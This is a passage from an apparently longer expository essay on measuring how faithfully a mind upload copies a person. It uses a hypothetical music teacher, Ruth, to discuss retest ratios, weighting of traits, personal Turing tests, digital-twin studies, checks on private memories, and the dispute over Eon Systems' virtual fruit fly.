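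Exact matching can even favour the worse of two copies. Suppose Ruth chose tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30%, with no pattern anyone could find. A perfect copy would have the same habit, so on any given morning it would match Ruth's choice with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A crude copy that always chose tea would score higher, matching her 70% of the time. The perfect copy would only prove more accurate over many mornings, when it would choose coffee about as often as Ruth did, while the crude copy never would.

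Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, uses a slot machine to illustrate the same problem. If a replica always paid out exactly what the original did, someone could use it to predict the original's results, but a slot machine has to be unpredictable. A replica with its own unpredictable results might therefore be more faithful.

Shores also concludes that noise could make a copy and its original diverge so much that copying a particular person produces somebody else. Shores argues that the brain's noise is "wild" in the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's sense, meaning that extreme events happen much more often than a bell curve would predict and each event continues to affect later ones. As evidence, Shores cites findings that neural activity has 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones.

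That evidence supports only part of the claim. A 1/f pattern suggests that fluctuations have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that extreme ones are common, since programmers can generate 1/f noise whose values follow an ordinary bell curve. Even if brains are wild in Mandelbrot's sense, the living Ruth would have been subject to the same noise, so two of her possible futures could differ from each other as much as the copy differs from either. Wild noise would then be a reason to accept a wider range of behaviour as characteristic of Ruth, and it wouldn't make copying any worse than going on living.

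Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, uses the example of a copied boat in *Individual Identities*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). However careful the carpenter is, one plank will be slightly too stiff and another slightly too weak. Minsky describes a mind as the way each state gives rise to the next, so replacing parts of a brain affects the mind only if it alters the succession of states. Applied strictly, this standard is almost as demanding as an exact match, because in a chaotic brain nearly any change will eventually alter the succession. The standard becomes usable if a change counts only when it pushes the copy outside the original's normal variation, which would require measuring that variation.

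### The retest baseline

The simplest way to measure Ruth's normal variation is to test her twice. The agreement between her two sets of answers is the retest baseline, and the copy's score is a ratio:

**agreement of the copy with the original ÷ agreement of the original with herself later**

Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions about her past, opinions and moods. Two weeks later she answers them again and gives the same answer to 80, so her baseline is 0.80. The copy gives Ruth's original answer to 68, so its ratio is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The 0.68 alone doesn't account for the 20 answers Ruth herself changed. The copy has 32 mismatches, only 12 more than she had. Researchers who build language models to imitate real people already use this kind of ratio.

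Ruth has to take both tests before the scan destroys her brain, when her illness may be making her answers less consistent than they used to be. The less consistent her answers are, the higher the copy scores. If she matched only 68 of her own answers, the same copy would score a perfect 1. The test itself may also cause some of the inconsistency. Linssen and Koene recommend checking that a test gives similar results regardless of who administers it or when, for example by splitting it in half and comparing the scores on each half.

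A ratio of 0.85 doesn't show which answers changed. Suppose 60 of the questions are about stable facts, such as the names of Ruth's family, and 40 are about her mood. Ruth repeats her answers to all 60 factual questions and to half of the others, which makes 80. The copy gets 48 of the factual questions right and matches half of the others, which makes 68. On mood, the copy matches Ruth as often as she matches herself, but it has lost a fifth of the facts that she never got wrong. It would be better to report separate ratios, 1.0 for mood and 0.8 for facts.

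It also counts every mismatch equally. Suppose one of the copy's 32 mismatches is about its favourite biscuit, and another is that it now thinks hitting a slow pupil is fine. Correcting either would raise the ratio from 0.85 to 0.8625. Some grave errors may not appear in the test at all. If the copy flew into a violent rage once in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 100 conversations would have about a 99% chance of missing it. Ruth's family would need to search separately for serious failures, using the situations most likely to provoke them.

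The ratio can also make a copy look more like Ruth than it is, since strangers agree on many things too. Suppose a randomly chosen retired music teacher gives Ruth's answer to 60 of the 100 questions. That stranger's ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, not far below the copy's 0.85. One remedy is to measure how much of the gap between the stranger's score and Ruth's own the copy closes: (0.68 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.40. By this measure, the copy has captured only 40% of what distinguishes Ruth's answers from the stranger's.

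A ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the copy is faithful either. In the tea example, Ruth would match her own earlier choice on 58% of mornings and the crude copy would match it on 70%, for a ratio of about 1.2. The copy scores higher only because its choices vary less than hers did.

### Which Ruth to compare the copy with

The retest ratio compares the copy with Ruth as she was shortly before the scan. Her family could instead compare it with the life she would have gone on to lead, or with what is typical of people in general or of people her age. Linssen and Koene mention both the individual original and "stereotyped brains" as possible standards for fidelity.

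To see how much this choice matters, we can assume that Ruth is not fatally ill and would otherwise have lived another ten years. The table shows how five possible copies would be judged at the end of that time, each on the described feature alone.

| Copy, ten years after the scan | Against Ruth at the scan | Against the life she would have led | Against the human norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't form new memories | Matches in what it remembers | Worse | Worse |
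| Hasn't slowed down with age | Matches | Better | Better than most people her age |
| Still has the effects of an old stroke | Matches | Matches, if she wouldn't have recovered | Worse |
| Has lost the effects of that stroke | Differs | Better | Matches |
| Still has early dementia, which hasn't progressed | Matches | Better | Worse |

The copy that can't form new memories shows why comparing it with Ruth as she was at the scan isn't enough. It could get the same excellent score every year on a test of her old memories. The living Ruth's score would have fallen as she forgot things, but she would also have met her grandchildren and learned new music. So a copy can keep matching the scan perfectly because it has lost the ability to change.

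If Ruth's copy still thinks as quickly at 81 as she did at 71, it no longer resembles the woman she would have become, but few people would call that a loss. But ageing might also have made Ruth more patient, or less afraid of what people thought of her. A copy that lacked the causes of those changes could have missed something she had reason to value.

A copy can inherit damage from its original or be damaged by the copying. If Ruth had a stroke at 60 and sometimes struggles to find words, a copy with the same difficulty is faithful, although it is impaired by the human norm. If Ruth instead spoke fluently and her copy struggles to find words because the software missed some synapses, that copy has lost something in copying, even though it could get the same score on a language test as the first copy. Both copies might need the same help, which is a good reason to consult the human norm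 as well.

With dementia, the family also has to choose which point in the person's life to compare the copy with. Suppose Ruth was scanned three years after her first symptoms, and the copy is confused but never gets worse, because the model omits the disease process. The copy matches Ruth as she was when scanned, and is much better off than she would have been three years later. Her husband may still find it a sad remnant, because he is comparing it with the woman he knew before she became ill. If the engineers used old letters and recordings to make the copy more like that woman, it would become less faithful to the brain they scanned.

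The life Ruth would have led is the hardest of these standards to apply. After a destructive scan, nobody can observe that life, so researchers would have to estimate it from people of similar age, health and habits. The estimate would be a range, since chance would have affected the biological Ruth too. If the scan left Ruth alive, she would provide one example of what could have happened, but having a copy might change her life. Ruth was in fact near the end of a fatal illness and would have lived only a few more months. A copy that has been running for ten years can't be worse than Ruth would have been at eighty-one, because she would have died before then.

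The human norm is easier to measure, but a copy could be average in every respect and have nothing of Ruth in it. Linssen and Koene also warn that norms can mislead when psychologists give people a test that was developed on people from a different culture.

These standards suit different purposes. Ruth as she was at the scan is the right comparison for deciding whether the engineers did their job, the life she would have led for deciding whether the copy has been deprived of something, and the human norm for deciding what support it needs. The timing of the test should also suit its purpose. Linssen and Koene suggest a first set of tests directly after the upload, because life as an emulation may change a person's goals. A difference that appears on the first day probably comes from the copying, but one that appears much later may come from how the copy has lived since.

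### When two minds are versions of one another

Ruth probably changed more between 21 and 71 than a good copy would differ from her at 71. Yet her family thinks of the young woman and the old one as versions of the same person. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked the general question in the title of a 2012 paper, *When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?*, which appeared in the *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* he co-edited for the International Journal of Machine Consciousness.

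One possible criterion counts two minds as versions of one another if their similarity, on some agreed measure, is at least 0.80. But suppose Ruth's similarity to herself ten years earlier was always 0.90, and the changes accumulated until, at 71, her similarity to herself at 21 was only 0.60. By this criterion, Ruth at 71 isn't a version of Ruth at 21, even though at every ten-year step between those ages she easily counts as a version of her earlier self.

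The criterion could instead require only that such a series exists, with each mind similar enough to the next. The old Ruth would then pass, but so would far too many other minds. Engineers could turn Ruth's copy into a copy of her sister through a thousand edits, each small enough to pass.

A better criterion would also consider what caused each step. One way to do this is to use Minsky's description of a mind as states giving rise to other states. Ruth's changes came mostly from her own earlier states and her experiences, while the edits came from outside. This distinction isn't sharp, since a stroke also changes a person from outside. Some philosophers treat survival as a matter of degree, so they don't need a sharp distinction.

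Even a perfect criterion of this kind wouldn't show how much a copy had lost. A copy with severe amnesia and a copy with nearly all of Ruth's memories might both be versions of her, and her family would still want to know which was better.

### Ranking two copies

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on several scales instead of giving one overall mark. Four of the scales describe what a model does: how complex its behaviour is, how much of a personality it has, whether it behaves correctly in situations unlike those in its data, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. On the personality scale, a model may have no traits, basic traits, scattered traits or a complete profile.

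Another seven scales describe how the model works: the accuracy of its connections, how much of the nervous system it includes, its variety of cell types, how far its connections can change (plasticity), the detail of each neuron, its neuromodulators, and its resolution in time. Most of the losses described earlier therefore have their own scale. A copy of Ruth with frozen connections would be at the bottom for plasticity, however accurate its wiring.

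Zanichelli and colleagues use these scales to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have to count as an emulation rather than a simulation. They also rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. These ratings measure how complete a model is, not how faithful it is to the original, so a copy could have realistic synapses that change as they should but still have somebody else's memories.

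Measurements of likeness can also take the form of a profile. Suppose that engineers make two copies of Ruth and calculate retest ratios for memory, temperament and musical skill:

| | Memory | Temperament | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Copy B, first attempt | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Copy B, after adjustment | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

At the first attempt, B is plainly a worse likeness than A. It scores lower on memory and the same on the other two measures, so nobody who cares about all three could reasonably prefer it. In general, one copy is plainly worse than another if it is worse on at least one measure and no better on any.

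After the adjustment, B is closer to Ruth in temperament and slightly closer in skill, but A remembers much more. Ranking the copies now requires weights for how much each measure matters. The weights for memory, temperament and skill are m, t and s, which add up to 1. A copy's total is its memory score times m, plus its temperament score times t, plus its skill score times s.

With equal weights, A scores 0.80 and B about 0.82. If memory has a weight of 0.5, temperament 0.3 and the third measure 0.2, A wins by 0.82 to 0.79. If memory and temperament swap weights, B wins by 0.83 to 0.78. A scores higher whenever m is greater than t + s/4, where m, t and s are the weights for memory, temperament and the third measure. More data could make the scores more accurate, but it couldn't show which weights are right.

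The choice of tests can also change the weights without anyone intending it. If researchers give Ruth's copies three memory tests and one test each for temperament and skill, and then take a simple average, memory makes up three-fifths of the score. Linssen and Koene say that there is no standard set of tests and that it isn't clear which existing tests overlap.

Another drawback of adding up scores is that a high score in one area can make up for a disaster in another. A copy with perfect memory and technique might get a good total even if it had become cruel. The family could deal with this by setting a minimum for each measure before comparing totals. Linssen and Koene propose legal minimum standards of fidelity, partly because they worry that people who can afford only a cheap emulation would have to live with mental or physical impairments.

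### Who should set the weights

Ruth has the best claim to decide how much each similarity counts when comparing her copies, since it was her life. She could write down her priorities before the scan, much as people write instructions about their future medical care. She might say that she would rather lose her technique than her memories of her pupils. But she would be choosing without knowing what it is like to live as a copy. Barnes presents evidence that non-disabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. This is a reason to treat some of Ruth's guesses with caution, especially those about which losses would be unbearable.

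A copy's opinion is poor evidence of how much was lost, because the copying may have changed the values it uses to judge the loss. If copy B has lost interest in Ruth's past, it will give memory a low weight and conclude that very little is missing. Copy A might likewise give temperament a low weight, so each could sincerely rank itself first. The copy's opinion should still count for a great deal in decisions about its future, such as whether to restore a lost memory, because it knows what its own life is like and has to live with the result.

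Ruth's relatives may notice things that she never wrote down. Her daughter might be the only person who can tell that the copy's jokes are less biting. But people who knew Ruth also have their own interests. A husband who suffered from her temper for forty years may prefer a gentler copy and call it the better likeness, while a former pupil may care only about how it plays.

Experts can say how reliable the tests are, which ones measure the same thing, and which small errors tend to lead to serious ones. That qualifies them to advise on minimum standards, but not to decide whether Ruth's temper mattered more than her technique. Linssen and Koene expect people and organisations to make different choices here, as they do about diet and food supplements, even if a broad consensus develops. They also expect companies to sell emulations of different quality at different prices. A company that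 ran Ruth's copy would have an obvious reason to play down whatever was expensive to preserve.

These roles can fit together if they are divided among several people. Experts could set the minimum standards, Ruth could leave instructions for ranking the copies that meet them, and her relatives could point out differences that the tests had missed. If A and B both passed and Ruth had left no instructions, the testers could answer "which is better?" only by giving the range of weights for which each copy scores higher.

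## Testing a copy by what it says and does

The simplest way for Ruth's family to judge the copy is to talk to it. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined a personal Turing test that turns this into an experiment. In one version, people who knew Ruth read unlabelled replies from her and from the copy and try to pick out hers. In the ordinary Turing test, a machine only has to pass for a human being. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes seeming human from seeming like a specific person, because a chatbot with an invented life story can seem human without resembling anyone in particular.

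Since the scan destroys Ruth's brain, she and the copy can't take the test at the same time. The testers would have to collect her answers before the scan, seal them, ask the copy the same questions later, and show the judges both sets. The judges then can't follow up on an odd answer, which is often how a friend would catch an impostor.

Brunet also proposes a score for the copy. If judges choosing between two candidates are right with frequency a, their distinguishing advantage is |2a − 1|, and the copy's score is 1 minus that advantage. Judges who guess are right half the time, so their advantage is 0 and the copy scores 1. If the judges always identify Ruth correctly, the copy scores 0. It also scores 0 if they always mistake it for Ruth, because they have still told the two apart perfectly and only swapped the names.

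If the copy passes, these judges found nothing that distinguished it from Ruth with the questions and time they had. That counts against the claim that the copy is unlike her, at least in conversation. It doesn't show whether the copy is an emulation or only a simulation, and the copy's sincere statements that it has survived add no evidence.

If the copy fails, the judges can detect a difference between it and Ruth, which may or may not be a loss. They might recognise the copy because it has forgotten Ruth's pupils, because it no longer makes her spelling mistakes, or just because it types at a different speed.

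### What friends can detect

Nobody has a human emulation to test. The only data on measuring likeness to a particular person come from studies in which researchers had language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) imitate real people. These imitations are simulations, so their scores don't predict how well an emulation would do, but they show how far the tests can be trusted.

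We need to know how well friends recognise each other. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten groups of three people who knew one another well. In each round, a questioner chatted by text with the other two for up to ten minutes. One of the two behaved normally, and the other impersonated that friend. The questioner identified the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not reliably better than chance. Those who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average. Closeness didn't consistently help. The group with the strongest ties never identified the right friend, while the two next closest groups always did.

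The game was hard by design. Players discussed imaginary emergencies, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules discouraged questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" because one good answer would decide the game.

Wellyanto and colleagues then built an artificial impostor for their lead author, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. It could search 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, and it had his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. It waited before replying and typed at 40 words a minute, so that its speed wouldn't give it away. In a study with twenty of his friends and colleagues, the questioners picked him over the system as the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend pretending to be him, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

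Neither result differs reliably from chance, but that isn't enough to count as passing. With 13 correct choices out of 20, the judges' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Brunet's formula gives them an advantage of 0.30, but people who guessed would average about 0.18 over 20 rounds, because the formula counts luck in either direction. If the true success rate were 65%, researchers would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from chance. A few evenings of questions from Ruth's relatives would be far too little to show that her copy was indistinguishable from her.

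How well the judges know the person also matters. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitations by different methods, all based on the same small language model. They used 60 questions, half everyday conversation and half about personal opinions. Judges ranked the volunteer's own reply and the five imitations by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Seven judges who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years ranked the real reply first more often than any of the imitations. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real replies. That imitation wouldn't get a perfect score on Brunet's measure, because the strangers weren't choosing at random. With one volunteer and twelve judges, the study can't show how large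 the gap between friends and strangers usually is.

The results also depended on the questions asked. Further training on the volunteer's messages mainly helped the model imitate everyday chat, while letting it look up old messages helped more with opinions. A copy of Ruth that talked like her but didn't share her convictions could therefore pass a test made up entirely of small talk.

*IMPersona* (2025) reports a larger trial, in which 114 participants judged imitations of 12 people. The best imitation passed 44% of the time and deceived some family members. The best one that relied on written instructions without further training passed 25% of the time. But, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out, the trial didn't include human impostors, so nobody knows whether a friend of the person would have done better.

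People can also be familiar with someone through their writings. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested this kind of familiarity in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), for which they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett, who was then alive, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best ones. Then they asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer from the five, which guessing would achieve 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well short of the 80% the researchers had predicted, and 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. The other 98 participants, who had no special background, were close to chance. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so an imitation could probably do better now.

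On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Judges compare an answer with their idea of the person, and an imitation that keeps to familiar themes may match that idea better than the person's real answer does. Ruth's former pupils, who remember her as fierce, might reject her real reply because it was too kind.

Longer tests might expose differences that ten minutes of chat can't. Brunet points out that ten exchanges spread over six months test different things from ten thousand in a week. Over months, a spouse could notice that a copy never changed its mind. Brunet also conjectures that a copy that knows its states can be saved and restored will act with less caution and commitment in the long run than someone who can't undo anything. Nobody has shown this, and any such effect would depend on what the copy believes about itself.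 If Ruth's copy didn't know it had a backup, the backup alone would give it no reason to behave differently.

### The Terasem experiment

The American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt has proposed an experiment in which psychologists would judge a digital copy of a person. Her organisation, the Terasem Movement, invites people to build a "mindfile", a digital store of their writings, photographs, videos, answers to psychological questionnaires and similar material. Future software, which she calls "mindware", would use the file to run a digital version of the person. A panel of expert psychologists would spend twenty-five hours assessing the person from the recorded material, then another twenty-five interviewing the software.

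Rothblatt hypothesizes that a person's consciousness is already latent in a sufficiently detailed mindfile and that the right software would bring it out. The experiment is meant to test the null hypothesis that no software run on a mindfile would have that consciousness. If the panel's two assessments agreed, Rothblatt would take this as evidence against the null hypothesis.

Agreement is hard to establish with a conventional statistical test, which assumes that two sets of measurements do not differ and looks for evidence against that assumption. A careless panel with few measurements could therefore easily find no difference. Suppose the panel rates Ruth and the software on a 100-point scale of warmth, and the gap is 2 points with a margin of error of 9. That result is consistent with no gap, but also with a gap of 11 points. A stricter design would set the largest acceptable gap in advance,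 say 5 points, and require evidence that the true gap was smaller. The software could not pass that test until the panel had measured more precisely.

The test is also partly circular, because the mindfile supplies both the material for the first assessment and the data for the software. If Ruth had kept her bad temper out of her letters and videos, the psychologists would miss it when they assessed her, the software would lack it, and the two assessments would match. To avoid this, the panel would have to assess the living Ruth in person and withhold the records of those sessions from the people who build the software.

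The main objection is that the experiment measures what the judges believe about consciousness. A psychologist who thinks that no computer could be conscious would reject any transcript, while one who thinks that talking like Ruth is enough would accept a good imitation. A different panel could reach the opposite result about the same software. Scientists normally check an instrument on cases where they already know the answer, but nobody can check a panel of psychologists this way because there is no agreed example of conscious software.

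The experiment could still work as a test of likeness. The testers could easily supply known cases by mixing in software built from other people's mindfiles and seeing whether the panel noticed that it wasn't based on Ruth. That would be a personal Turing test with professional judges, but it wouldn't show whether the software was conscious.

### Digital twins and the generic person

Researchers can also test an imitation without relying on judges' impressions, by asking it and the person the same questions and counting how often they agree. An imitation built for this purpose is often called a digital twin. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An artificial interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two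 hours about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered questionnaires and played economic games for real money. They repeated these measures two weeks later, which provided a baseline for how consistently people match their own earlier answers. For each person, the language model received the interview, the survey answers or both, and had to predict answers that the researchers had held back.

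The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The first column of figures below gives Park and colleagues' results, and the other two are calculated from them. The second column gives the retest ratio. The third gives the share of the gap that each method closes between the score from always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers.

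| Source of the predicted answers | Agreement with the person | Retest ratio | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Language model given demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Language model given interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
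| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The first row gives everybody the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual. Its retest ratio is still 0.75, which might sound like a decent likeness. Adding details such as a person's age, sex, race and region barely improves the ratio. The interviews make a real difference, but on the stricter measure, the best model that hadn't trained on other people's answers covers two-thirds of the distance from the first row to a perfect score, which is less impressive than its ratio of 0.92.

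A generic answerer can do even better when the questions are easy. Suppose Ruth answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them, 90% of retired music teachers with her background give the same answer, and on the other 20 they are evenly split. A program that gives the majority's answer, and guesses when there is no majority, will match a typical member of the group on 72 of the first 80 and 10 of the last 20. If it does this well with Ruth, who repeats 90 of her own answers at a retest, its ratio is 82 / 90 = 0.91. Park and colleagues achieved about the same ratio with an interview and a survey, but this program uses only Ruth's background.

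Knowing the group doesn't help on 28 of the questions: the 20 even splits and the 8 on which Ruth disagrees with the majority. The program gets only 10 of those right, or 36%. Testers should compare only the answers that Ruth repeated at the retest, since some of her unusual answers may have been slips.

The most important control is to check whether the copy's answers are closer to Ruth's than to those of other people of the same age, sex and background. Testers could put the questions to twenty other women who grew up in similar places and taught music for a living. If the copy had captured only what these women have in common, each of the 21 would be equally likely to be its closest match, so it would match Ruth best about 5% of the time. A copy that matched her best on several separate sets of questions would have to contain something specific to her. Including her sister among the twenty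 would make the control stricter, because the sisters also share a childhood.

Park and colleagues ran a related check on 200 of their participants, comparing each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Simulations based on demographic data agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interview and survey data agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, so the richer data made them more individual. This is a weaker control than twenty real women would be, because the generic simulation is also machine-generated.

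Other researchers have found much less individuality. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports on twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested in 19 new studies. Their average accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, while twins given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, a difference well within chance. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.2. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same, and 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. A twin that always gives a middling answer can score well on accuracy because it is seldom far wrong, but it can't show who is unusual. The survey answers did help on correlation, where the full twins did markedly better than the demographic ones.

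The two studies used different models and measures, so they can't be compared directly. One likely reason for the gap is that the General Social Survey asks about work, religion and family, which people also discuss when they tell their life stories, while the 19 studies covered less familiar topics. Park and colleagues' results from economic games, where participants decided how much real money to share or risk, fit this explanation. The simulations with interview and survey data had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, so knowing what people said about themselves didn't help to predict what they would do with money. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

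This is a reason to test the actions of Ruth's copy as well as its opinions. The testers could have it teach a nervous pupil, sit through a dull committee meeting, or divide money between two relatives, and compare its behavior with records of how she behaved in similar situations. A copy made from her brain might do well on these tests even if a model made from her interviews did not, because it could reproduce habits she never described.

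### Private, checkable memories

A copy may give an accurate answer by inferring it rather than remembering it. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained a direct answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If Ruth's letters show that she played in a youth orchestra, a language model can guess that she travelled by coach to concerts and was sometimes homesick.

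The diary-trained model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe would probably invent any childhood event that the diary left out. The best questions for telling remembering from guessing are therefore about events that Ruth remembered but that appear in none of the records available to the copy's builders. Wellyanto and colleagues kept these questions out of their game.

Before the scan, Ruth could describe twenty such events to a tester independent of the engineers. Each would need separate evidence, such as a witness or a receipt in a locked box, because her memory could be wrong. The tester would also make up twenty plausible events that never happened. After the scan, the copy would be asked about all forty events in random order and could always answer that it didn't remember.

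Suppose each real event has a question with about ten plausible answers, such as which friend was with Ruth when she got lost in Vienna. Someone guessing every answer would get two of the twenty right on average, with about a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting eight or more. A copy that got twelve right must have some source of information about Ruth's life. The invented events would help show how the copy fills gaps. A diary-based model might describe most of them in detail, while a good emulation would reject all but the few that Ruth herself might have falsely remembered. To allow for Ruth's own lapses of memory, she should take the same test some weeks after describing the events.

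The testers should also train a language model on every available record of Ruth, including her letters, messages and photographs, and ask it the same questions. If it did as well as the copy, the answers were probably in the records after all. If the copy did much better, and nobody had leaked the answers, the extra information must have come from the scan. That result would be much stronger evidence that the copy's memories derive from Ruth's brain than a personal Turing test could provide. It still wouldn't settle whether remembering Vienna feels like anything to the copy.

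A low score would be harder to interpret. The scan might have missed the memories, or the copy might have them but be unable to recall them without a reminder, as often happens with people. The testers could give the copy a hint and see whether it remembered more, as long as they gave the rival model the same hint.

Once Ruth is dead, nobody can replace the questions that the testers have used. Each question works properly only once, because the copy may learn the answer from the way people react, and a relative could give away several answers in conversation. The testers also can't ask Ruth about the holiday that her daughter remembers and the copy doesn't. If a tester had asked her before the scan, the family would know whether the copy had lost the memory or Ruth had already forgotten the holiday herself.

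The memories a copy is least likely to have learned from records are also the hardest to check. If Ruth once spent an afternoon alone in an empty church and never told anyone, the copy couldn't have taken the story from a record, but the testers would have nothing to check it against. She could write it down for them, but then someone would have to keep the paper from the engineers. Otherwise, her family could check the memory only by luck, such as by finding an unopened letter that confirms what the copy has already told them.

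## Testing a copy by what happens inside it

To find out whether Ruth's copy is an emulation or only a simulation, researchers would have to compare the activity of its simulated neurons with activity in a living brain. They can't do this for a person yet, but a dispute about a fruit fly shows what such a comparison would involve.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that crosses a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae and eats a slice of banana. Beside the fly, points of light flicker in the shape of a fly's brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called the result a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy".

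### What the 91% measured

Andregg's announcement doesn't explain what the fly got right 91% of the time. Eon Systems' longer technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came out two days later and never mentions the figure. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article in The Verge, the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates complains that the number is still unexplained.

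The figure probably comes from an earlier paper about the brain model that Eon used. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91% of 164 predictions made with the model agreed with experiments on living flies. Philip Shiu, the paper's first author, also worked on the virtual fly. If this is the source, the figure doesn't measure how the virtual fly behaves, because the model in the paper had no body. The model predicted things such as whether a type of neuron responds to sugar, or whether activating it makes a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with.

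The 91% also looks better than it is. Most of the 164 predictions seem to come from a single experiment, in which Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of those did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But 92 of the types have no effect on the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right 87% of the time. Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% when this experiment is excluded.

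Eon's launch text, which appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, says the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure may come from the same experiment.

### How the virtual fly works

The brain model has about 140,000 neurons, all following the same simple rule. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. When another neuron signals to it, the voltage rises or falls in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, then leaks back towards its resting value. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, signals to its own targets and resets. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire model. Shiu and colleagues took the connections from a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, and used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits its targets. They took the other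 settings from earlier research, leaving only one number to adjust, the strength of a single synapse.

Eon connected this model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built. The brain and body then take turns:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
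3. The program reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "turn left", "go forward", "groom" or "feed".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the output neurons in the third step are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A fly has over 1,000 of them. Eon Systems used a few and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body.

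In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn these signals into coordinated movements of six legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, points out that Eon simulated none of these neurons. Instead, the legs are moved by controllers in the virtual body, which engineers trained to walk by imitating real flies. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to study steering, but it means the video can't show whether the copied brain could produce a walk.

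Vision contributes even less. A separate model of the fly's visual system feeds activity into the brain model, but Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

Some of these gaps are now easier to close. The wiring diagram Eon used left out the nerve cord, but the map of a male fly that Januszewski and Jain described in September 2026 includes it. A wiring diagram still doesn't show how strongly a given rate of firing should bend a leg, though.

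### Would a script have done as well?

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a programmer replaced the whole brain model with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, the brain emulation organisation where Linssen and Koene work, argues that the trained body can turn almost any signal into a plausible step, so even a random number generator or another animal's brain could appear to behave like a fly. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, a long-time advocate of brain preservation, called the video misleading. He expects a real upload to show every neuron behaving as it would in a living fly doing the same things.

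The critics are right about the video. According to EPFL, the Swiss university where researchers developed NeuroMechFly, the body model could already simulate a fly finding its way around obstacles and reacting to sights and smells. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers got a digital fly to move under the control of a neural network based on a roundworm's wiring, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, which reports on their preprint. The worm has no legs, so its wiring can't have evolved to control a fly's six legs.

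The worm experiment shows that a lifelike walk is not evidence of a fly's brain, although it didn't exactly repeat Eon's demonstration. It used deep learning, which can adjust a network's settings until the network performs a task, while Eon's brain model had no such training.

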